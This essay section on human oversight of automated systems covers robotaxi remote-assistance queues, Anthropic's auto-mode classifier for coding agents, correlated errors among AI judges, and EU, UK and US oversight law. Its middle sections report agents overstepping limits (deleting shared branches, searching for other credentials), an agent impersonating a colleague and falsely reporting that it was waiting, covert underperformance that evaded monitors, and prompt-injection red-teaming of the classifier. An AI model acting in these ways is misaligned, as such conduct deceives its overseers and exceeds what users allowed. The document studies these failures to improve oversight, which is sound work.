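### Remedies for an overloaded queue

The table applies five remedies to the invented surge of 120 questions a minute.

| Remedy | Assumption | Waiting after ten minutes | Longest wait |
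|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 800 | 20 minutes |
| Triage | A tenth of questions are urgent and go first | 800 | Under a minute if urgent, 21 minutes if not |
| Batching | One answer serves three cars at the same junction | Almost none | Under a minute |
| Reserve staff | Twenty more assistants start after five minutes | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| Fewer requests | The software settles half the questions itself | 200 | 5 minutes |
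| Safe default | Cars wait somewhere out of the traffic | 800 | 20 minutes, but without blocking the road |

Triage does little harm to the non-urgent cars, but someone has to know which cases are urgent. A stalled car may not detect that it is blocking a fire engine's route to a fire. On 20 December the mayor was sending such information to the chief executive by text message, so a triage system needs a way to receive it from the emergency services. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a form of triage.

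Batching applies one answer to many cases, so it works only if the cases are alike, and a wrong answer affects all of them. In Austin, an assistant's wrong answer about a school bus sent one car past it. If that answer had been applied to every car waiting behind the bus, they could all have passed it too.

Reserve staff need training before the emergency. Waymo's assistants must pass a certification test for each type of request, so the company could not have office workers fill in for the evening. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wants Waymo to employ more people and to be able to add many more in emergencies. Reserve staff are expensive because they are not needed most of the time, but they can do other work if they can leave it within minutes.

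Waymo has concentrated on reducing the number of requests its cars send to human assistants. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an alert inside the company. Marking a region removes a human check from each crossing. How much safety this loses depends on how often assistants used to tell a car not to go, which Waymo has not published. If they almost always approved the crossing, the check added delay and little safety.

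A safe default limits the harm when every other remedy falls short. Waymo says that its cars usually resolve a question before a remote assistant replies, but at traffic lights that were out, some cars waited for the answer. Doing nothing while waiting is the cautious choice for many AI systems, but a car that does nothing in an intersection can block an ambulance. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars often pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time. Smith says that a system whose cars simply pause in a live traffic lane, as a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation. Pulling over has limits too, because hundreds of cars may not all find space at the kerb.

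California has since required driverless car companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026). Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the order. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The DMV's announcement mentions no deadline for answering queries sent by the cars.

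Later surges had other causes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still got stuck, and one of them blocked traffic at a flooded intersection. Having fewer cars on the road helps whatever the cause of a surge, whereas marking a blackout region doesn't help with floods or flat batteries.

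### An automated check on a coding agent

Another way to shorten a queue is to let a second AI system review most of the cases. Anthropic has done this with Claude Code's "auto mode", in which an automated check decides whether the coding agent may carry out an action. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

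Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead unchecked. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later.
2. For most other actions, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, a classifier makes a quick decision to allow or block. The classifier is itself a Claude model, with instructions to err towards blocking.
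3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier looks again, this time reasoning through the case, and makes the final decision.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running where no user can answer, it stops.

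The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left the explanations out so that a persuasive justification from the agent could not sway the decision.

Auto mode has more than 20 default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on unfamiliar code or services, and skipping reviews or disturbing other people's work. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

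The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, even if the user asks for them. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add prohibitions of their own.

Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look cut this to 0.4%. But the second look also let more harmful actions through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

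An invented example shows why Anthropic accepted this. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful. The quick decision alone would stop about nine of them and raise about 850 false alarms. With the second look, the check would stop about eight and raise about 40 false alarms. If a person had to review each alarm, relying on the quick decision alone would catch one more harmful action but add about 810 requests to read, which would likely cause approval fatigue.

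These results also give a rough idea of how much human review remains. The check blocks about four in every 1,000 harmless actions, so it interrupts far less often than a prompt for every action would. Many blocks never reach a person because the agent finds another route. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May 2026 had included at least one block. The share of sessions that a person should have looked at could be higher or lower.

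### How strong is the evidence for auto mode?

In the controlled experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode did much better than people clicking through prompts. It also did better in Anthropic's data from real use, though those data are harder to interpret. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data.

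Both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged, so the published gap could appear even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all 24 in each mode. If they also flagged 976 harmless sessions under auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 24 in 1,000, or 2.4%. If they flagged only 357 harmless sessions under manual approval, it would be 24 in 381, or 6.3%.

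The comparison could also understate how much the check helps if people save auto mode for long, ambitious tasks, because those sessions have more opportunities for harm. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many of every 1,000 sessions in each mode were harmful, for tasks of similar length and type.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks the classifier had missed, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks combined, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

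On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the improvement did not come only from memorising the examples. It also missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught. An update can therefore make a checker worse on some cases while improving it overall, as it can with the model under review. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, the 7% is weak evidence of how often the check fails in ordinary use.

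Anthropic also commissioned a test from another company, Trajectory Labs, in which web pages and other outside material contained hidden instructions for the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without the classifier, and at that rate one would expect fewer than one success in 720 attempts. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's contribution.

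Anthropic describes switching to auto mode as a clear improvement for someone who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who had been reading every request carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What an automated checker can miss

A classifier doesn't tire, but people wrote its rules with particular failures in mind. Anthropic says it tuned the classifier to catch agents that overstep their instructions or misjudge an action's effects, because it had seen both in its own testing. The classifier can generalise to some extent, since it is instructed to judge an action's real effect rather than match the wording of a command. But it is still designed to catch dangerous actions, and many failures involve none. It would have passed the agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group, because analysing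 the wrong data doesn't delete or leak anything.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A checker might have blocked the renaming, but it would have found nothing forbidden in the waiting, which used up the rest of the run.

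Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, long before its effects showed. A checker that reads only the final answer could therefore catch the error only long after it entered, and flagging a problem does little good unless someone or something responds to the flag.

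Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent AI judge reading the unused evidence could have detected most of these failures. They base this on what such a judge could have seen, and did not test whether one would catch the errors. The study included only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice their mistakes and recover. An AI model did the annotation, although the researchers compared its findings with existing human labels.

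An AI judge may not be very independent of the model it reviews. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they were from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

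A model that checks other models' work will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out what determines this blind spot. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

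P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When two models each accept 10% of false claims, the share that both accept depends on how correlated their errors are. It is 1% if the errors are independent and about 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

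The study behind those two correlations tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims, mostly by reading their internal activity. By one method of reading it, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. By another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Choosing a checker from a different company is therefore a weak safeguard unless that checker is also accurate.

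Adding more checkers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Adding a different type of software may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that graded work against a rubric repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automated judge. The cause is unclear, and some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders.

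One partial remedy is to look for errors that models share, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the method misses shared errors when both models consistently prefer the false claim, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right.

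None of these experiments measured auto mode. Its classifier and the agent are both Claude models, which is a reason to expect some shared mistakes. But their errors may be less alike because they see different information and have different jobs. Human reviewers are not reliably independent either, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped very few of the commands that the classifier missed.

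Poor work can also be harder for a checker to recognise than a dangerous command. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly failed to notice when a model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

Automated checks can also recreate the queue they were meant to remove. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other credentials, a search that auto mode would block. If a company's login service fails, hundreds of its agents could hit the same error, be blocked three times in a row and turn to their users within minutes. Those users would suddenly have many unfamiliar requests to review after weeks of seeing hardly any. A company that runs many agents therefore needs the same preparations as a robotaxi fleet, including an alert for sudden rises in blocks and a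 way to pause all the agents at once.

### Who should do what?

Waymo wants its cars to make the driving decisions, with people giving occasional advice. Its incident managers are on duty around the clock to handle emergencies that affect the service. San Francisco officials want Waymo to keep enough staff for a crisis, answer the city promptly and remove its own stalled cars. Both agree that the city has relied too much on police and firefighters to move stalled cars. They still disagree largely about capacity, with Waymo emphasising fewer questions and Mahmood wanting more people to answer them. The invented surge is a reason to combine the two, since halving the questions cuts the longest wait to five minutes, and a modest reserve of staff could then deal with most of what is left.

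For AI agents, Anthropic proposes that the classifier review routine actions and that absolute rules stop the worst ones. People would step in after repeated blocks and examine high-stakes changes themselves. Wang and colleagues' results support adding independent judges, a task definition that the agents can't change midway, and repeated checks of the agents' beliefs against the actual state of the system.

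Kasneci and Kasneci would instead sort actions by risk before anyone judges them, with stricter checks for the riskier categories. If the classifier wrongly labels a dangerous action as safe, the action reaches a person under Anthropic's arrangement only if the user has chosen to review that type of change. Kasneci and Kasneci's arrangement would still send it to further review because of its category.

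Sorting by risk is practical only if the risky categories are small. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 20 of which change a live database. Checking every action for five seconds would take about 14 hours, and few of those checks would be of much use. Spending five minutes on each of the 20 database changes would take 100 minutes, so an engineer could review them properly and still have time to examine a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed.

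## What do laws and standards require of human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also sorts AI by risk and requires human oversight only of "high-risk" systems. These include tools that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The requirement doesn't normally cover an agent that edits software, and driverless cars fall mostly under separate vehicle law. The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The company that makes the head-scan tool is a provider, and the radiologist's hospital is a deployer.

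### Which failures the AI Act covers

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. A provider must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system for its intended purpose, and evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and any others discovered after sale. It must then adopt measures against the known and reasonably foreseeable risks.

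Read literally, that last step leaves out risks that emerge only after sale. But the provider repeats the process, so a risk it discovers this year is a known risk in next year's analysis. The wording therefore mainly delays protection. Article 9 also leaves out risks that the provider could not reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A hospital that gives radiologists too little time to read scans probably creates such a risk.

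Article 14, on human oversight, has a different limit. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise the risks that may emerge when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Only the use has to be foreseeable, so if the head-scan tool files a finding under the wrong patient's name during ordinary work, that failure is within the aim of Article 14 even if nobody had thought of it.

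The provider has a lot of control over this limit, because the AI Act defines the intended purpose as whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If a provider sells a tool for adults' scans and a hospital uses it on children, Article 14 applies only if the provider could reasonably have foreseen that misuse.

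The provider must supply the system in a form that enables reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

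These abilities cover all four steps of catching a failure, and the first explicitly includes unexpected failures. To help reviewers catch unexpected failures, the provider has to rely on general aids, such as showing the scan beside the tool's verdict. The provider only has to make it possible for reviewers to catch failures, so it could comply even if they went on to miss most of them. The item on automation bias is an especially modest requirement, since people in several experiments followed or overlooked a machine's errors after being warned.

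When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act also bars the deployer from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could deprive someone of their liberty.

### Who owes what to whom

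| Who | What they owe | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | A system that people can oversee, with instructions | Deployer |
| Deployer | Competent reviewers with training, authority and support | No named person; authorities enforce the duty |
| Deployer | Prompt news of risks and serious incidents | Provider and national authority |
| Deployer | Notice that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them | Affected people |
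| Provider | Monitoring after sale, and reports of serious incidents | National authority |

The EU AI Act gives reviewers no duties of their own. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources, and it sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case. An employer could argue that a trained reviewer who has to check 400 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, has the necessary support, and a regulator could disagree.

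Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so they may miss failures that the provider did not foresee. If the instructions list five failure modes, a deployer may look for only those five. However, deployers must suspend the system whenever they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, even if the instructions don't mention that risk.

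The Act's duties on general staff training have become weaker. It originally required providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. The stricter wording in Article 26 still covers people who oversee high-risk systems.

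### Where news of a new failure should travel

Suppose an employer uses a tool that ranks job applicants. After an update, a reviewer notices that it gives low ranks to good candidates with gaps in their employment, most of them women. Article 26 doesn't prescribe how she should tell her employer, so the company needs its own escalation path for that step. What the employer must do next depends on what she has found:

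1. **An oddity.** The employer tells the provider where relevant. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime, and deployers are one source of those data.
2. **A possible risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.** The employer must suspend the tool and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority.
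3. **A serious incident.** The employer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against the women could qualify.

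Article 73 then requires the provider to report to the authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if necessary to meet the deadline. It must investigate and correct the problem, but it must inform the authorities before any investigation that could hide the cause by altering the system. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified.

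A deployer that can't reach the provider takes over these reporting duties. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it hasn't answered within 24 hours, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields.

The head-scan tool is a medical device, so reports about it under Article 73 cover only breaches of fundamental rights. Medical device law governs the reporting of deaths and injuries.

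The reporting rules are weakest for errors that reviewers catch in time. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) presents reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. But if the reviewer notices the tool's error before anyone loses a job, there is no serious incident to report. The employer must still tell the authority if the error suggests a wider risk. Otherwise, the provider may be the only one told. The Act requires a provider to correct a system that breaches its requirements and to inform deployers, but a provider might decide that a single caught error isn't a breach. Other employers could then meet the same failure unprepared. Providers could prevent this by sending every deployer a short notice of each new failure pattern, which the Act doesn't forbid.

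### When the duties begin

The main duties were to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Articles 9, 14 and 26 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
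| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 |

The reporting duties in the last row probably have little practical force before December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter from the three sections it postponed. But these articles bind providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed.

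Many systems will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market on its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. According to the Omnibus, selling one unit before that date exempts later copies of the same model. A private clinic could therefore buy an unchanged tool in 2031 without the oversight duties applying, if someone else had bought one in 2027. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid significant redesigns, including ones that would make a system easier to oversee.

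### Standards and guidance

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The Commission announced the first such publication for high-risk AI on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management.

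The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is at an earlier stage. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft in August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's contents list includes clauses on how quickly a person must react, overloaded reviewers, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible. It also includes a clause on testing for automation bias, which would go beyond the Act's request for awareness of that bias. The draft distinguishes review after the event, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Its section on risk starts by identifying scenarios, as an engineer's failure analysis does. None of its headings refers to unexpected failures, although the general clauses on overriding and stopping a system would help with those too.

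A companion standard on risk management, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. To save time, the two European standards organisations decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards that receive a positive response at the comment stage (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They will address the comments on those standards in the next version, so the first edition could contain flaws that reviewers have already pointed out. The process has also drawn criticism for secrecy, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

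Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission had to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, and it published a draft for comment that September (European Commission's *AI Act* (2025)). Guidance on monitoring after sale, with an optional template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin. The Omnibus also calls for guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26 but sets no date for them. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published its own recommendations on human oversight and plans to update them as the European documents appear.

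Nobody has yet settled what evidence of compliance a regulator should accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but it can't show whether anyone would press it in time.

### Automated decisions in data protection law

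Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars organisations from making decisions by automated means alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

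This rule gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything, because having one might take the decision outside the ban. EU regulators anticipated this in guidelines revised in 2018, which require meaningful oversight rather than a token gesture, by a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a wider digital package, but negotiations were still under way in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

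The UK has relaxed its version of the rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a significant decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can make most such decisions if they inform the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted.

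The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains meaningful involvement in its guidance on AI, which it put under review after the 2025 Act. Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and be able to overrule the system. If they routinely agree with it and can't show that they assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. Evidence of assessment matters because a careful reviewer will also agree with an accurate system most of the time. An employer could ask reviewers to record a short reason for every refusal and for some approvals.

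### US rules for federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but the White House sets rules for federal agencies. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, suitable human oversight, and a way for affected people to appeal. Where feasible, the system needs a fail-safe that limits serious harm.

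An agency that can't follow these practices must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum's monitoring duty extends to unforeseen circumstances and changes after deployment, so it has roughly the same aim as the EU provision on "unexpected performance". The memorandum binds agencies, not private companies, and a later administration can replace it without an act of Congress.

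### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a suitable person can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green disputed that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

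Green's first criticism is that people often can't do what the policies ask. He draws on research in which people judged an algorithm's accuracy poorly and overrode it in ways that made decisions less accurate or less fair. An official given discretion may therefore use it on the wrong cases. Requiring "meaningful" involvement doesn't solve this, since an official may have time, training and authority and still fail to recognise the algorithm's errors.

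His other criticism is that such a policy may lead officials to accept a tool they would otherwise have rejected, because they believe a human check will catch its mistakes. In *Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because judges could disagree with the score and would receive written warnings about its limits. The court did so without proof that judges could tell a bad score from a good one. When such a tool fails, its maker and the agency using it can blame the official who should have caught the error.

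Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm and a plan for overseeing it, the agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could refuse approval. For example, a welfare office that wanted to score benefit claims for fraud would first have to test whether its caseworkers can identify wrongly flagged claims. If they can't, the office couldn't rely on their oversight to make the algorithm acceptable.

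Green's standard would block some bad tools early, but a long approval process could also delay a tool that would reduce the mistakes the welfare office already makes. The standard is also hard to meet for unexpected failures. An agency can test caseworkers only on errors that somebody thought to include, so even good evidence gathered before adoption does not show how they would handle a new one. Approval should therefore expire or depend on continued testing once the tool is in use.

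### Can oversight be made effective?

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) offer a more hopeful answer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer can be effective if she meets four conditions:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | A case in which it was missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does or its effects | An employee who can report a fault but not pause the tool |
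| Epistemic access | A good enough understanding of the system and the situation | The 737 MAX crews, who faced several conflicting alerts |
| Self-control | The ability to direct her own attention and actions | The Uber test driver, after 19 minutes with nothing to do |
| Fitting intentions | The aim of preventing the relevant harm | The recruiters who earned more by following a biased model |

The examples, which are not theirs, show how the conditions divide "people are bad at oversight" into separate problems that an organisation can work on by granting more authority, improving the display, shortening shifts or changing what it rewards. Article 14 addresses power and understanding in some detail, but it covers self-control only through its line on automation bias and does not mention the reviewer's incentives. An employer who pays reviewers for each case they clear could therefore comply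 with its wording and still undermine the oversight.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2024) starts from the same pessimistic evidence as Green and accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He finds that the AI Act gives little guidance on making overseers effective. His remedy draws on democratic government, which is designed with checks on officials because they are expected to fail. He proposes six principles: overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively where possible, have limited powers, answer to courts and other bodies, and work transparently. A hospital could apply these principles by rotating its reviewers, requiring written reasons for important overrides and letting an outside body examine a sample.

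These replies leave much of Green's argument unanswered. Sterz and colleagues state what effective oversight needs, but they do not show how often real workplaces provide it or what that would cost. Laux's checks can catch a careless or biased overseer, but a committee of people with the same blind spot can still miss a new failure. The positions are also compatible, since an agency could use the four conditions to design its oversight, add Laux's checks, and still have to prove that the result works before adopting the tool. The remaining disagreement is largely about what should happen when evidence is missing. Green would bar an agency from adopting a tool until the agency has shown that people can oversee it, whereas the AI Act lets a provider sell the tool once the provider has built in suitable measures and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

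### The moral crumple zone

The phrase "moral crumple zone", which Passi and Singh apply to overseers of AI agents, comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of a complex system can take the blame for a crash despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers.

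One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close, not the valve's position. The panel misled the operators about what they most needed to know, but early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes.

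The fatal Uber crash in Tempe had a similarly uneven outcome. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she was looking at her phone, but she had no control over Uber's decisions, such as removing the second crew member.

Elish's argument implies that liability should follow control. If a reviewer could see the error, had time to consider it and ignored it, holding her partly responsible is fair and may encourage care. If her employer gave her only 72 seconds per case, or the provider's screen hid the evidence, most of the responsibility belongs to the employer or provider. Otherwise, companies could cheaply protect themselves from liability by adding a reviewer who has little chance of catching errors.

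The EU AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so a hospital that never trained its radiologist can't meet Article 26 just by having her present. The Act doesn't settle who compensates an injured patient, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective tool injures a patient, its manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient because a radiologist also failed to catch the error. This gives manufacturers less reason to rely on a reviewer to limit their liability, but it doesn't stop a hospital from disciplining the radiologist. The directive also covers mainly physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data, so a job applicant whom a tool ranked unfairly would have to use discrimination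 or data protection law instead.

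## How can an organisation test whether its oversight works?

An organisation can satisfy the law on human oversight without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch. Most review software records how often reviewers approve the system's output and how long they take, but good and bad oversight can produce the same figures. To tell good oversight from bad, the organisation has to check reviewers' decisions against the right answers, or give reviewers outputs with known errors and see whether they catch them.

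### What approval and override rates leave open

Suppose reviewers approve 98% of an AI system's contract summaries. If 2% of the summaries contain errors, the reviewers may have caught every one, or they may have rejected accurate summaries and approved ones with errors. If 10% contain errors, the reviewers missed at least four fifths of them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a machine that errs is not really reviewing. This holds only over a long period, because a careful reviewer may see no errors in a short one. If 1% of cases are wrong, she has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases.

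Frequent overrides don't necessarily mean better oversight, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, so someone has to read a selection of the cases. Recording the type of each override also helps. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) separates changes that refine a decision from changes that replace it. An insurance reviewer who keeps the AI's decision to pay a claim but rewrites the explanation has found a much smaller problem than one who reverses the decision.

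| Measure | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | What to record beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The system is accurate | Reviewers approve without looking | Error rate in a random sample of approved cases |
| Many overrides | Reviewers are alert | They overrule correct answers | Share of overrides that a second reader supports |
| Short review times | The cases are easy | Reviewers skim | Length and difficulty of each case |
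| Few incident reports | Little goes wrong | Staff don't notice problems or fear reporting them | Errors found by other means |

Trends can be more informative than single figures. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that stay flat while an agent's work grows more complex. Reviewers could also have become faster with practice, so this pattern justifies a closer look but doesn't prove inattention.

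### A description to test against

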